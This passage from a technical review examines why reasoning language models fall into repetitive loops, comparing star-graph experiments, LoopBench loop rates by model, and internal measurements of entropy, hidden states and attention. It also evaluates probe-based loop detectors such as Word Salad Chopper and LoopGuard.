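To apply this to language models, Pipis and colleagues treat a step as a short stretch of tokens. The log-probability of a stretch is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so ordinary next-token training also fits the probabilities of whole steps. But greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Suppose all five forward steps begin with "Let" and the step back begins with "Wait". Then "Let" has a probability of 0.7 and "Wait" has 0.3, so greedy decoding picks "Let" and goes forward. The mechanism causes a loop when the options all start with different tokens, and it is unclear how common this is in real traces.

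#### The star-graph experiment

To check the mechanism in a trained network, Pipis and colleagues adapted a puzzle by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024). In its star-shaped graph, a start node leads to a central root, and five separate paths run from the root to five end points, one of which is the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the labels of the start and the goal, and has to write out a walk from start to goal.

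The only difficult decision is at the root, where the model has to know which of the five paths ends at the goal. Every other node has a single way forward, which the model can look up in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan had found that transformers trained on next-token prediction fail to learn the decision at the root.

In the training walks, each move goes forward with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. In a version that also includes exploration, the walk leaves the root along the correct path with probability 0.5, takes one of the wrong paths with probability 0.2, and returns to the start with probability 0.3. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million such sequences.

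At temperature 0, a perfect learner would walk straight to the goal, but the trained model went back and forth between the start and the root, as the proposition predicts. Raising the temperature reduced the loops and, in the version with exploration, increased accuracy from near zero. But the walks stayed long, averaging 67.4 nodes at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Temperature can't close that gap. Sampling lets the model leave the loop between the start and the root, but the model still has to try many paths before it happens on the right one. To reach the goal from the start without a setback, the walk has to get to the root (probability 0.7), choose the correct path (0.5) and make three more forward moves (0.7 each), which a perfect learner does on 12% of attempts. If the probability of choosing the correct path is only 0.14, the figure falls to 3.4%. Pipis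 and colleagues compare this to the OpenThinker3 students, whose responses remain longer than their teacher's at high temperatures, and call temperature a stopgap.

On shorter paths, where the choice at the root is easier to learn, the same transformer reached near-perfect accuracy with little looping. The researchers then used these paths to isolate the effect of model size, and enlarged the set of node labels to make the task harder for small models. At temperature 0, the 12-layer model never went back from the root to the start, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. Besides looping, the 1-layer model invented connections that weren't in the graph.

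The small models gave the step back an even higher probability than the proposition predicts. According to the proposition, this probability stays at 0.3, but averaged over walks, it was 0.36 in the 2-layer model and 0.53 in the 1-layer model. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks are biased towards a move that is both common and simple, but they have not tested this.

### Errors that persist over time

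The digit problem looks different from the letter problem because the student did go forward, but made the same mistake each time. Pipis and colleagues attribute such loops to "temporally correlated errors", meaning that a model's small errors at a decision are likely to recur when it next faces a similar decision.

Pipis and colleagues removed the hard choice from the star graph to study this on its own. Each new training walk chooses among the five paths with equal probability every time it visits the root. If it ends at the wrong point, it returns to the start and tries again. There is no correct path to identify, so a perfect learner would assign a probability of 0.2 to each.

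The trained model came close. Its most probable path had a probability of about 0.21 on average, an error that hardly matters when the model samples at temperature 1. Greedy decoding, however, always takes the most probable path. Between consecutive visits to the root, the top-ranked path stayed the same in 80.46% of cases and the second-ranked path in 60.29%, compared with about 20% for unrelated rankings. If the errors were random from one visit to the next, the top-ranked path would change more often and the walk would soon try all five paths.

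Under greedy decoding, the model has just taken the top-ranked path, so a tendency to copy its latest move would be enough to keep that path on top. Copying would not explain why the second-ranked path, which the model has not just taken, also keeps its place. This suggests that the whole ranking carries over, which is plausible because the same weights are processing nearly the same situation.

A small change to the training walks removes these loops. After a walk visits a path, the researchers lower that path's probability by a fixed margin and divide the difference among the unvisited paths. With a margin of 0.1, the first path's probability drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and the other four rise to 0.225 each. An error of 0.01 can no longer make the visited path the most likely choice. The model trained on these walks reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never took the same path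 twice.

Raising the temperature also helps more here than in the hard version of the puzzle. At high temperatures, the model's walks were about as long as a perfect learner's, because the underlying probabilities were already nearly right.

#### When both mechanisms act together

Correlated errors of this kind are too small to explain the digit problem alone. At temperature 0.7, the teacher fixed the mistake in 50 of 50 samples, so its distribution clearly favoured one continuation, while the student fixed it in only 19. Pipis and colleagues think the two mechanisms together explain the problem better, and they built a version of the puzzle to demonstrate this.

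This graph has ten paths. In the training walks, the correct path has a probability of 0.5 and four of the nine wrong paths have 0.125 each. The model can't distinguish the correct path from the others. But after it has followed a wrong path to its end and returned, the walk so far identifies that path as one of the four wrong ones used in training, so the best estimate of its probability is 0.125. The other nine paths share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The path that has just failed is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding takes it again.

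Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), the trained model visited its most-used path an average of 16.89 times per walk, where a perfect learner would need one visit. It reached the goal in 15.0% of these walks, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1. So a model can repeat a mistake even after it has registered the failure, and despite training data that strongly favoured the right choice.

### How a loop gains strength

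Both mechanisms explain how a loop starts. Once a loop has started, self-reinforcement makes it harder for the model to leave, as in earlier language models. In the two OpenThinker3-1.5B traces, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began.

In the version of the star-graph puzzle with exploration, the probability that the original model would go back from the root stayed roughly constant however often it had done so. Pipis and colleagues then replaced 0.1% of the training walks with ones that only alternate between the start and the root. In the retrained model, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as the number of visits grew. In the version without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, the change raised the average number of returns to the start from 6.16 to 33.52 and lowered accuracy from 19.83% to 9.95%.

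A simple calculation shows why one looping walk in a thousand is enough. A round trip from the root to the start and back has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in a normal walk and 1 in a looping one. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is looping by nearly five. A learner with perfect knowledge of the training data would put those odds at about 1 to 700 on its first visit to the root and about 17 to 1 after six round trips, so it would then rightly expect another.

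The growing confidence is thus a correct inference from the training data, and learning errors are needed only to start the loop. A perfect learner would go forward on its first visit and never collect the evidence for that confidence. Pipis and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a catalyst. This fits their results on correlated errors, where it took 1% of looping walks to produce the effect, and the probability of the most-visited path then rose from 0.209 to 0.797 by the tenth visit. They report that a similar bias did not change the model trained with a margin of 0.1, which had no loops to strengthen.

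For real models, Pipis and colleagues suggest that repeated passages in the pretraining data play the same role as the looping walks. Web text does contain such passages, but the researchers did not test whether removing them would weaken the effect.

### How far the graph results carry over

The small transformers reproduce the main patterns in the AIME results. They loop more when they are smaller, the problem is harder or the temperature is lower, and in the hard version of the puzzle their output stays too long at high temperatures. A much simpler account would also predict most of this. Weaker models get stuck more often, and a model that has learned to go back over its work will do so when it is stuck.

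The risk-aversion account differs from other explanations in claiming that the probability of the correct step has spread over several alternatives that the model can't tell apart. Pipis and colleagues can observe this directly in the puzzle, because there are only five paths and they can read off the probability of each. They have no such measurement for a real trace. The sampled continuations show that the student rarely takes a useful step, but not whether the lost probability has spread over such alternatives. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the same step can be worded in countless ways, which makes it hard to group continuations into distinct options, and that several causes may act at once. They also expect errors that build up over a long trace to contribute, as the teacher's failure on the digit problem suggests.

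The Phi-4 loops fit the account less well, because these models have already found the answer when they start repeating themselves and only have to stop. Even if stopping counts as the hard step, it isn't clear what the model would be confusing it with. The researchers offer no firm explanation, but they note that the Phi-4 models learned from o3-mini's output, while the others they tested learned from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen.

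It is also unclear how well the account applies to models trained by reinforcement learning, which have no teacher to imitate. Pipis and colleagues argue that such training resembles imitating the best of several attempts by the model itself, so a gap remains between the source of the data and the learner. Their only direct evidence comes from the pair of Phi-4 models, where light reinforcement learning left the loop rate about the same.

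The sizes of the effects in the puzzle depend on details of the training. For the October 2026 revision, the researchers corrected an error in how they had padded the synthetic training sequences, then retrained the models. The average length at temperature 1 in the hard version fell from 105.5 to 67.4, and the two figures for agreement between consecutive visits fell from 96.7% and 76.7% to 80.46% and 60.29%. Both mechanisms still appeared, but more weakly, and the results on real models did not change.

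If learning errors cause the loops, the remedy is to change the training. Pipis and colleagues propose making the training examples easier for small models to learn from. One way would be to add a short hint wherever the student's loss on a teacher's traces is high. They have not tried this on a reasoning model. The closest they come to a demonstration is the margin experiment, which relied on knowing exactly which paths a walk had already taken.

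## LoopBench and what changes inside a model when it loops

Pipis and colleagues mostly studied the text of the traces and the next-token probabilities. Duan and colleagues also examined how hidden states and attention weights change before and during a loop. They needed many loops to study, so they built LoopBench from the kinds of problems that seemed most likely to cause them.

### The 700 problems

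LoopBench has seven tasks with 100 problems each. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places, and four require a long series of steps that depend on one another. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the problems, and the researchers kept those that typically need more than 100 reasoning steps.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Square root | √99980001 to 700 decimal places, digit by digit |
| Long division | 1 ÷ 13,631 to 350 decimal places |
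| Newton's iteration | The fifth root of 590,255,551 to 500 decimal places |
| Truth-teller puzzles | 30 people stand in a circle, and each says that exactly two of the next three are lying |
| Logical paradox | 16 logicians in a grid deduce hidden numbers from each other's announcements |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of 20 disks in the fewest moves |
| Path planning | Find a shortest path through a four-dimensional grid with obstacles |

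A standard instruction tells the model to be "meticulous, conscientious, and by-the-book" and to show every step and every intermediate quantity. For the Tower of Hanoi example, that would mean listing 1,048,575 moves. A description of the pattern would be an acceptable answer, but the instruction pushes the model towards writing out every move.

Several of the published examples are also faulty. In the path-planning example, the model has to get from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) by changing one coordinate by 1 at a time, and it may not enter a point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each move changes the sum by 1, so every route passes through a point with a sum of 3, and no valid path exists. In the puzzle with 16 logicians, each one is told that every row adds up to 50 and can see the other three numbers in their row. Each could therefore work out the missing number at once, but in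 the puzzle nobody knows anything for 35 rounds.

In one looping trace, Qwen3-32B was given a puzzle about twelve people who either lie or tell the truth. It found the only two consistent answers, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. But it reasoned that such a puzzle should have a single solution, concluded that it must have made a mistake, and repeated the same search for the mistake until it was cut off. Like the Phi-4 models that found the answer and couldn't stop, it had already solved the problem. Duan and colleagues describe the typical trigger of a statement loop as an impasse, where the model can't derive a solution but doesn't stop. On LoopBench, some of these impasses come from the problem and not from the model's limitations.

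### Loop rates by type of model

Duan and colleagues ran the open models at three temperatures, always with a repetition penalty of 1.1. The rates below are for temperature 0.6, with top-k at 15 and top-p at 0.9. The commercial models ran at their providers' default settings, so their rates aren't strictly comparable with those of the open models.

| Model | Type | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
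|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 44.86% | 17.14% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24.57% | 16.86% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning | 13.43% | 27.81% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Reasoning | 8.72% | 13.71% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 6.29% | 9.14% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 5.77% | 24.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 2.86% | 17.91% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | Instruction-tuned | 0.00% | 24.95% |
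| Gemma-2-27B | Base | 2.05% | 13.52% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Base | 0.19% | 20.57% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking | Commercial service | 4.86% | 18.57% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Commercial service | 1.28% | 11.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | Commercial service | 0.29% | 5.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | Commercial service | 0.29% | 4.43% |

Numerical loops are common in every type of open model. Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. No base or instruction-tuned model exceeds 3% at this temperature, though the base model Gemma-2-27B reaches 8.28% at temperature 0.1. Rates vary widely among reasoning models. Qwen3-32B's rate of 4.29% is much closer to that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than to that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

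R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is also a distilled student, trained on traces from a later version of R1, but it has a lower rate of statement loops than Qwen3-8B (10.43%). So distillation doesn't always produce a model that loops a lot, although this comparison can't show whether the student loops more than its own teacher.

The commercial models, all from 2025, looped less than most of the open ones. Duan and colleagues tested six of the commercial models with and without thinking. Thinking raised the rate of statement loops in all six, usually by about a percentage point or less, and lowered the rate of numerical loops in five.

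On standard tests, loops were much rarer. At temperature 0.6, no model looped on more than three of the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Even at temperature 0.1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on five of them, or about 17%. Pipis and colleagues measured 49% for the same model with greedy decoding on two years of AIME problems. The repetition penalty, the slightly higher temperature and the different counting rules could all contribute to the gap.

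#### What the numerical rate counts

The 500-token threshold for numerical loops rests on the assumption that no problem requires more than 500 digits, but the square-root example requires 700. Since 99980001 is 9999 squared, the correct answer to 700 decimal places is 9999 followed by a decimal point and 700 zeros. If each digit is a token, a model that gives this correct answer is counted as looping.

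Most numerical loops are real failures, though. In one trace, gpt-oss-20B had to calculate 1 ÷ 193 to 250 decimal places. It worked through the long division one remainder at a time and correctly found that the digits repeat after 192 places. Then it began copying the digits in a single line, and after a few dozen it got stuck repeating an incorrect block of 25. The arithmetic went well while each step contained a new remainder, and the loop began once the model was writing only digits. This fits Duan and colleagues' view that numerical loops start when periodic digits fill the recent context.

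The rates also use all 700 problems as the denominator, although only 300 are arithmetic. If all of Qwen3-32B's numerical loops (26.43%) occurred on those 300, it looped on about 62% of them. Some models must also produce numerical loops on other problems, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 360 numerical loops at temperature 0.1, more than the number of arithmetic problems.

### The disagreement over model size

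Duan and colleagues reported no significant correlation between a model's size and its tendency to loop, and concluded that loops come from the way these models generate text rather than from limited capacity. But Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Most of this disagreement disappears when models are grouped by family.

| Model | Statement loops at temperature 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Numerical loops at temperature 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
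|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% / 44.9% / 3.9% | 30.6% / 17.1% / 14.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.1% / 37.1% / 2.1% | 30.4% / 19.1% / 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4% / 36.0% / 2.2% | 21.4% / 14.0% / 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% / 10.4% / 2.1% | 25.3% / 18.9% / 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.1% / 5.4% / 1.3% | 29.6% / 22.0% / 13.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% / 4.3% / 0.9% | 33.4% / 26.4% / 18.0% |

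The smallest model has the most statement loops in both families and at all three temperatures. This agrees with Pipis and colleagues, who also compared models within families. The 14B and 32B models have similar rates, and with 700 problems a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be chance.

Across families, training matters so much more than size that it hides the effect of size. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has more than eight times as many statement loops as Qwen3-32B. Across all twelve open reasoning models, the correlation between parameter count and statement loops at temperature 0.6 is only about −0.2. So Duan and colleagues are right about the pooled data, but the weak correlation doesn't show that capacity is irrelevant.

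Numerical loops are an exception. In the Qwen3 family they become more common with size at every temperature, while in the distilled family the 32B model has the fewest. Combined, the two kinds of loop total 29%, 27% and 31% for the three Qwen3 models at temperature 0.6, which looks flat only because the trends cancel out. Larger models may more often write out hundreds of digits when told to, which would give them more opportunities to loop. They may also more often find correct answers that the rule counts as loops. Neither explanation has been tested.

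A third study, *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also found an advantage for larger models, which generated text for longer before collapsing into repetition. It used prompts designed to cause loops in long documents. Its benchmark is also called LoopBench, but it is a different one.

The two kinds of loop in the table also respond differently to temperature. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 removes most of the statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but few of its numerical loops. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rise from 19.7% at temperature 0.1 to 38.9% at 1.0, while statement loops fall from 33.4% to 9.0%. Numerical loops may rise partly because fewer traces get stuck on a sentence before reaching the digits.

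### Entropy at the loop onset

Duan and colleagues made their internal measurements mainly on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. The simplest of these is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% have an entropy of about 0.83, while two with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% have an entropy of about 0.008. In the published plots for both models and both kinds of loop, entropy moves up and down during normal reasoning, then drops towards zero at the loop onset and stays there. The plots show individual traces, with non-looping traces for comparison, rather than averages over a large sample.

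Low entropy can't explain how a loop began. Entropy is computed from the next-token probabilities, so a drop to near zero just means that the model has become nearly certain of the next token. Something else must cause that certainty, and self-reinforcement is enough to cause it.

Duan and colleagues describe the drop in entropy as immediate, whereas Pipis and colleagues saw confidence rise only as the text repeated. The difference matters because repetition couldn't have caused the drop if entropy fell before the second copy of a passage. But the two descriptions may fit the same data. Three copies of a 50-token passage take up 150 tokens, or 1.5% of the width of a plot covering 10,000 tokens, so a rise in confidence over three copies would look like a vertical step. The two groups may also have marked the onset at slightly different points.

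### Hidden states from one cycle to the next

The next measurement compares the hidden states of the same token in successive cycles of a loop. In one statement loop by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, each cycle contains a paragraph break followed by "But". Duan and colleagues took the hidden state at this token in cycle $k$ and in cycle $k-1$, and computed the cosine similarity at every layer:

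$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The distance between them is 0 only when their lengths match as well. As the loop went on, the similarity between the states of recurring tokens approached 1 and the distance approached 0. Two loops by Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, as did the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. In normal reasoning, the states of recurring tokens differed much more.

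Duan and colleagues call this a "state collapse" and regard it as evidence that a loop is a distinct internal state. But a hidden state depends only on the tokens so far and their positions. When the last several hundred tokens match those from one cycle earlier, we should expect similar hidden states whatever caused the repetition.

Xu and colleagues give a derivation that makes this more precise. Attention weights come from scores, and each score compares a query vector $q_t$, computed at the current position $t$, with a key vector $k_i$, computed at an earlier position $i$. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate these vectors in a way that makes the score depend on the distance between the positions:

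$$s_{t,i} = \sum_j \big(q_t^{(j)}\big)^{\top} R\big(\omega_j(t-i)\big)\,k_i^{(j)}$$

The index $j$ runs over pairs of coordinates, and $R$ rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance $t-i$. Suppose the text repeats every $P$ tokens and the queries and keys repeat with it, so that $q_t \approx q_{t-P}$ and $k_i \approx k_{i-P}$. The distance between the two positions is the same one cycle earlier, so

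$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

The model therefore distributes its attention over the repeated text in nearly the same way in each cycle. This helps explain why a loop is stable, since similar states lead to similar predictions, which produce the same text again. But the derivation assumes the repetition from the start, so it does not explain how a loop starts.

Duan and colleagues compared loops only with normal reasoning, where the same word appears in different contexts, so the collapse could be an effect of repeated text in general. To test this, one could insert a passage many times into the trace of a model that isn't looping and check whether its hidden states become equally similar. The classifiers they trained to tell looping states from normal ones could also be detecting the repeated text itself.

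### Reasoning graphs

The most informative measurements are those from before the loop starts, because verbatim repetition can't have caused a change that came before it. To look for early changes, Duan and colleagues turned traces into graphs. For each sentence in a looping trace, they averaged its tokens' final-layer hidden states, then sorted the sentences into 200 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. Each cluster is a node, and moving from one sentence to the next follows an edge.

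Before the wording repeats, the path starts to alternate among a small set of clusters. In this phase, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B writes sentences such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem" and "Wait, let me think differently", which fall into the same cluster. Once a statement loop has begun, the path goes round the same few nodes because the sentences are identical. Duan and colleagues conclude that semantic repetition precedes verbatim repetition. They show this for a handful of traces from the two models, and the letter problem in the study by Pipis and colleagues followed the same course.

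The clusters are an imperfect measure of semantic repetition. Any trace with more than 200 sentences has to return to some cluster, so a return means little unless it is part of a regular pattern. Sentences can also share a cluster because they have the same function. A model that works through twenty cases and rejects each with "No valid pairs, therefore invalid" would alternate between a few clusters while making steady progress. To rule this out, we would need to know how often traces that end normally go through similar phases, but all the graphs shown are of loops.

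Still, semantic repetition is a more plausible cause than low entropy or similar hidden states, because it comes first. It might lead to a statement loop by filling the context with near-copies until one wording becomes the most probable continuation. Or it might only be an early sign that the model is stuck, in which case being stuck causes both the semantic repetition and the loop. To tell these apart, researchers could replace the near-copies with a single summary sentence and see whether the model still falls into a loop.

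#### Cycles in successful reasoning

Returning to an earlier state isn't necessarily a fault. Duan and colleagues took the graph method from *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), which used it to study why reasoning models succeed. Minegishi and colleagues also used 200 clusters, but they treated each line of a trace as a step and clustered the steps from all the problems in a dataset together. They counted a cycle when a trace left a node and later came back to it, ignoring immediate repeats.

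By this measure, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has about five cycles per problem, clearly more than its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The share of traces with a cycle rises with difficulty, from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) through MATH500 to AIME 2024. Across the four distilled Qwen models from 1.5B to 32B, the number of cycles on AIME 2024 increases with size, and the largest model is also the most accurate. Minegishi and colleagues infer that going back over earlier steps improves the reasoning.

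The 14B model was an exception. All of its traces contained a cycle, a higher share than for the 32B model, but it was less accurate. The researchers attribute this to traces in which the model kept switching between languages. They accept that some cycles are redundant and link these to overthinking.

Trace length could also explain part of the relationship between cycles and accuracy. If traces moved at random among 200 nodes, a 10-step trace would contain about 0.2 pairs of non-adjacent visits to the same node on average, and a 100-step trace about 24. Reasoning models write much longer traces than base models, and traces for hard problems are longer than those for easy ones, so the longer traces should have more cycles in both cases even if the extra steps achieve nothing. Four models are also too few to establish that cycles cause the higher accuracy.

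*Beyond Scalars* (2026) compares correct and incorrect reasoning more directly. It classifies the steps of a trace as reflection, exploration or certainty and measures how often one follows another. Incorrect reasoning returns from exploration to reflection 37% of the time, compared with 25% for correct reasoning. After a step of certainty, incorrect reasoning returns to reflection about 51% of the time, twice as often as correct reasoning. Correct reasoning is therefore more likely to stay with a conclusion once it has reached one. Hard problems could produce both more errors and more returns to reflection, so these figures don't show that the returns cause the errors.

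A graph of 200 nodes doesn't show whether the model has gained any information between visits to the same node. A model that returns to "let me check again" after ruling out a case has made progress, even though it is at the same node. In a harmful loop, it returns with no new information and leaves by the same edge.

### Attention to "But" and "Wait" before a loop

Duan and colleagues suspect that reflective words at the start of sentences help trigger statement loops. They chose "But", "Wait", "Maybe", "Alternatively" and similar words because models tend to be uncertain at these points, so the entropy there is high. They compared 50 looping traces with 50 others, counting these words in each phase and measuring the share of attention they received.

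Both quantities were highest in a fixed window just before the loop onset. They were lower in the earlier part of the looping traces, in a window after the loop had begun, and in traces that didn't loop. For five of the words, a related set of plots shows how much attention each occurrence gives to earlier occurrences of the same word, which also rises before the onset. These plots leave out the most recent 128 tokens and the first few tokens, which usually receive a lot of attention.

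This is the largest of the internal comparisons apart from the classifiers, and the change comes before the verbatim repetition. But the total attention these words receive depends partly on how many of them there are. If each "But" receives 0.1% of the attention, 20 of them receive 2% and 40 receive 4%. To show an abnormal focus on these words, the researchers would need to report the attention per occurrence.

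Duan and colleagues conclude that the concentration of attention drives statement loops. The data are equally consistent with a simpler explanation: the model gets stuck and tries one idea after another, beginning each attempt with "But" or "Wait". The words would then be a symptom of being stuck. However, attention to an earlier "But" could help the model copy whatever followed it, which would contribute to verbatim repetition. Blocking attention between these words shortly before the loop is expected to begin, without changing the text, would test whether this attention helps cause the loop.

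### Attention during a loop

The last measurement, of attention, concerns how loops persist. Both models attend mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, with little in between, so a plot of the weights is shaped like a V. The first tokens act as "attention sinks", which receive large weights almost regardless of their content. During a loop, the most recent tokens are all repeated text. Duan and colleagues argue that this makes the next repetition more likely, which adds still more repeated text. They also show that attention to repeated text outside the last 128 tokens increases as a loop continues.

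The V shape also appears in normal generation, so it can't distinguish a loop. At most, it makes a model vulnerable once repetition has begun. The increase in attention could also reflect the amount of repeated text. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then loops for another 10,000, half of the context is repetition, and uniform attention would give it half the weight.

Xu and colleagues come closest to a causal test. As a model writes, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and later tokens can attend only to what is in the cache. Their method, LoopGuard, checks the latest 256 tokens for signs of a loop, such as few distinct tokens and long runs of high confidence. When the signs persist, it deletes the repeated text from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text from outside the loop.

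The experiments compared LoopGuard with the full cache on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, using greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. The prompts asked for structured data from long news articles or told the model to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly, so the responses were not reasoning traces. A response counted as a loop if it had few distinct tokens, compressed to 12% of its size or less, and ran almost to the limit. With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of responses looped, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard.

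So these loops continue because the model can still attend to the repeated text. This doesn't show that an unusual attention pattern sustains them, because deleting a passage from the cache removes both the text and the attention to it. StreamingLLM, which Xu and colleagues included for comparison, comes closer to isolating the V shape. It keeps only the first tokens and a window of recent ones, so the model can't attend to anything in between. On the draft-and-correct prompts, it raised the loop rate from 93.5% to 97.2% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 94.7% to 98.4% in Llama3.2-1B. These increases are consistent with Duan and colleagues' account, but the rates were already so close to 100% that the size of the effect is hard to judge.

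LoopGuard also intervened 4.8 times per response on average. Deleting the repeated text usually stopped the repetition for a while, but the models often started looping again.

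## Detecting and predicting loops from hidden states

Hidden states inside a loop differ from those of normal reasoning, so a probe should be able to tell them apart. Researchers have built some probes to detect a loop that has already started, so that the serving software can stop it. Others try to predict a loop before it starts, which is much harder because the text isn't repeating yet.

The studies usually report a probe's AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen looping example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use, or whether an alarm would come before the loop or long after it started.

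### Word Salad Chopper

Xie and colleagues designed Word Salad Chopper to stop loops while the model is still writing. They collected 1,000 traces from each model and labelled the chunks between blank lines with their similarity rule, which treats everything after the chopping point as word salad. They then trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the blank-line token that ends each chunk. That token has almost no meaning of its own, but its hidden state reflects the text before it.

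During generation, the probe gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1. The program interrupts generation when two consecutive chunks of at least ten tokens score above 0.5, or when five consecutive shorter ones do. It deletes the latest chunk, appends the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem", and lets the model continue, usually for up to 4,000 tokens. The model doesn't have to answer immediately, and sometimes it starts looping again.

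In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly added 6,270 and 3,737 to get 10,007, but got 9,997 when it added the second number in parts. Its chain of thought then kept returning to the discrepancy. After the cut, it resolved the discrepancy within the 4,000 tokens.

With greedy decoding, the probe for this model classified 90% to 94% of chunks correctly on four benchmarks, with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.99. At temperature 0.6 it did about as well on three of them, but on AIME 2025 its accuracy fell to 78% and its AUC to 0.80.

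That drop may be partly due to the labels, which are based on the assumption that a model never recovers after the chopping point. This is nearly true at temperature 0, where 82% to 98% of the 7B model's chunks after that point are near-copies of earlier ones. At temperature 0.6 on AIME 2025, only 14% are, so most of the text that would be labeled word salad is new.

The next table gives the results on GPQA-Diamond. Wasted tokens are those in word salad chunks, counted at temperature 0 before and after the intervention.

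| Model | Wasted tokens, before and after | Length saved at temperature 0 | Accuracy change, in points | Length saved at temperature 0.6 | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4%, 5.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 26.7% | −0.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.9%, 4.2% | 53.5% | −2.5 | 13.8% | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.6%, 5.6% | 39.1% | 0 | 6.5% | 0 |

The savings are large at temperature 0 but much smaller at 0.6, the temperature DeepSeek recommends, where there is less repetition to remove. The accuracy losses are small in both cases, and a change of 2.5 points on 198 questions is five answers.

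The program also cuts many traces that were not stuck. On GSM8K at temperature 0.6, cutting without letting the model continue lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%. Endless loops rarely produce a correct answer, so most of this loss must come from responses that would have finished correctly if left alone. Letting the model continue brought accuracy back to 89.7%, so the continuation repairs the damage from unnecessary cuts as well as rescuing stuck traces.

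Xie and colleagues argue that sampling penalties are too disruptive to be an alternative. The results for the frequency penalty support this claim, since it lowered the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%. But the presence penalty lowered accuracy by only one point on MATH-500 and raised it by five on GPQA-Diamond.

### Whether models are aware of their loops

A simple probe can detect from a hidden state that a model is trapped in a loop, which is why Xie and colleagues call such models "self-aware". But the probe may only be detecting that much of the text has occurred before. In the trace about 9,997, the score was close to zero the first time the model worked on the sum and still only 0.00004 when it did so again 46 chunks later. By chunk 430 it had reached 1. If the probe measures repetition, we would expect its score to rise in this way as copies accumulate.

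One way to separate the two explanations is to probe a model while it reads a repetitive trace written by another model. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) did this in *Speculative Probing*, though their aim was to build monitors that need little compute. They collected about 10,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-Plus and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to label those with "obvious meaningless repetitive thinking". They then passed the traces through four other models and trained several kinds of probe on the resulting activations.

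On a balanced test set of 200 traces, the probes were 82.5% to 91.5% accurate. Even with MiniCPM4.1-8B, which is outside the Qwen family, accuracy was 82.5% to 87%. These models were only reading the traces, so none was stuck in a loop itself. Hidden states can evidently encode repetition whether or not the model generated the text, so a probe's ability to detect it is not evidence that a model represents itself as stuck in a loop.

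A stronger claim would need evidence that the model uses the signal, for example to stop, or can report the loop when asked. Xie and colleagues tested neither, but they found that models rarely escape loops at temperature 0, which suggests that the models make little use of the information if it is available to them.

### A running sum that warns of statement loops

Duan and colleagues also began with probes for loops in progress. They trained three kinds of classifier on the final-layer hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. For statement loops, they averaged the states over each sentence. The AUCs were between 0.996 and 1, and a linear classifier did as well as the more complex ones. Repeated text alone could produce such a clear separation.

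For early warning, they took the linear classifier for statement loops and applied it to each new sentence. The score $x_i$ of sentence $i$ is positive if its hidden states look more like a loop than like normal reasoning. A single high score could be a fluke, so they used a cumulative sum, a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a noisy series:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

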